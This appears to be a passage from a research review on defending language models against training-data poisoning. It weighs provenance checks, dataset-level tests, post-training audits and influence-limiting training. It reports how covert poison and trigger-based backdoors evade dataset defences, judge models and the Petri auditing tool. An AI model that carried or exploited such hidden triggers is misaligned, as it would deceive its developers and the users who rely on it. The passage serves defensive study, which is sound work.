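A developer can restrict where data comes from instead of trying to recognise poison in it. *Phantom Transfer* recommends provenance checks, which establish who supplied a dataset and whether it has changed, but does not test them. The indirect evidence for this approach is fairly good. A hash check detects replaced data however ordinary the replacement looks, and Kloft and Laskov's formula shows how limiting an attacker's share of the data can limit the damage to a detector. The covert poison's effect also depends on its share of the dataset, so a developer could cap how much comes from any one supplier.

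A cap would do less against a backdoor that needs only 250 documents. It also requires reliable identities, but the distillation campaigns Anthropic described used thousands of fraudulent accounts. Provenance checks can't help if a trusted supplier is dishonest or has unknowingly used a poisoned model to write the data.

Dataset-level tests have a different advantage, which is that they can combine weak evidence from many records. The classifier trained on the covert poison had to choose between clean data and the four subjects, and was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. That accuracy is nearly useless for judging one record, but over 1,000 records, guessing would give about 200 right answers, with a standard deviation of 13, so 300 would be far too many to explain by chance. A developer might therefore be able to reject a dataset without knowing which records were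 bad. However, Draganov and colleagues used the classifier only to discard individual records, and a real defender would not have labelled examples of the same poison to train it on.

Qi and colleagues' results partly support dataset-level tests, since poison became harder to hide as the amount of it grew. They also show the main weakness of these tests, since the poison evaded four defences that all looked for patterns across the dataset.

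Post-training audits test what the model has learned, so they don't depend on how innocent the training records look. Draganov and colleagues asked models trained on the pro-Reagan data questions such as "What's your favorite thing?" and used GPT-5 to judge whether something was wrong. It flagged the poisoned models in every test, compared with 30% of tests for an unpoisoned Gemma 3. However, it rarely identified what was wrong, and mentioned Reagan in at most 40% of its explanations for any model.

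The audits did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Direct questions then raised suspicion in 80% of the tests on Gemma 3, but in 20% or fewer on the other three models, compared with 10% for the unpoisoned model. The judge never identified the backdoor from the answers. Petri, a tool in which one language model questions another, gave poisoned and clean models similar scores, with or without a trigger. An auditor who can also read the training data may have more evidence, as Egler and colleagues' agent did, but *Phantom Transfer*'s records contain very few clues. Draganov and colleagues suggest comparing a model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning, but did not try it.

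The remaining approach is to limit how much a few records can affect the model during training. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) lists several methods, including combining the predictions of many models and limiting the size of the changes that training makes to a model. It reports that its own method eliminated various poisoning attacks while the model still learned well from clean examples.

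Voting shows how such a limit can work. Suppose a developer trains 101 models, each on a separate part of the data, and takes a majority vote. Twenty poisoned records can then change at most 20 votes, whatever they contain and however much the attacker knows. But to guarantee a majority against 250 poisoned documents, the developer would need at least 501 models, even if all the clean models agree, and each would be trained on only about 0.2% of the text. That may be reasonable for a small classifier, but not for a large language model.

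Limiting the influence of each record requires fewer resources, but 250 small changes in the same direction can still add up. Limiting influence can also backfire. Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from relying heavily on any one record, sometimes made their classifiers more vulnerable because they became less able to fit the small fraction of poisoned records.
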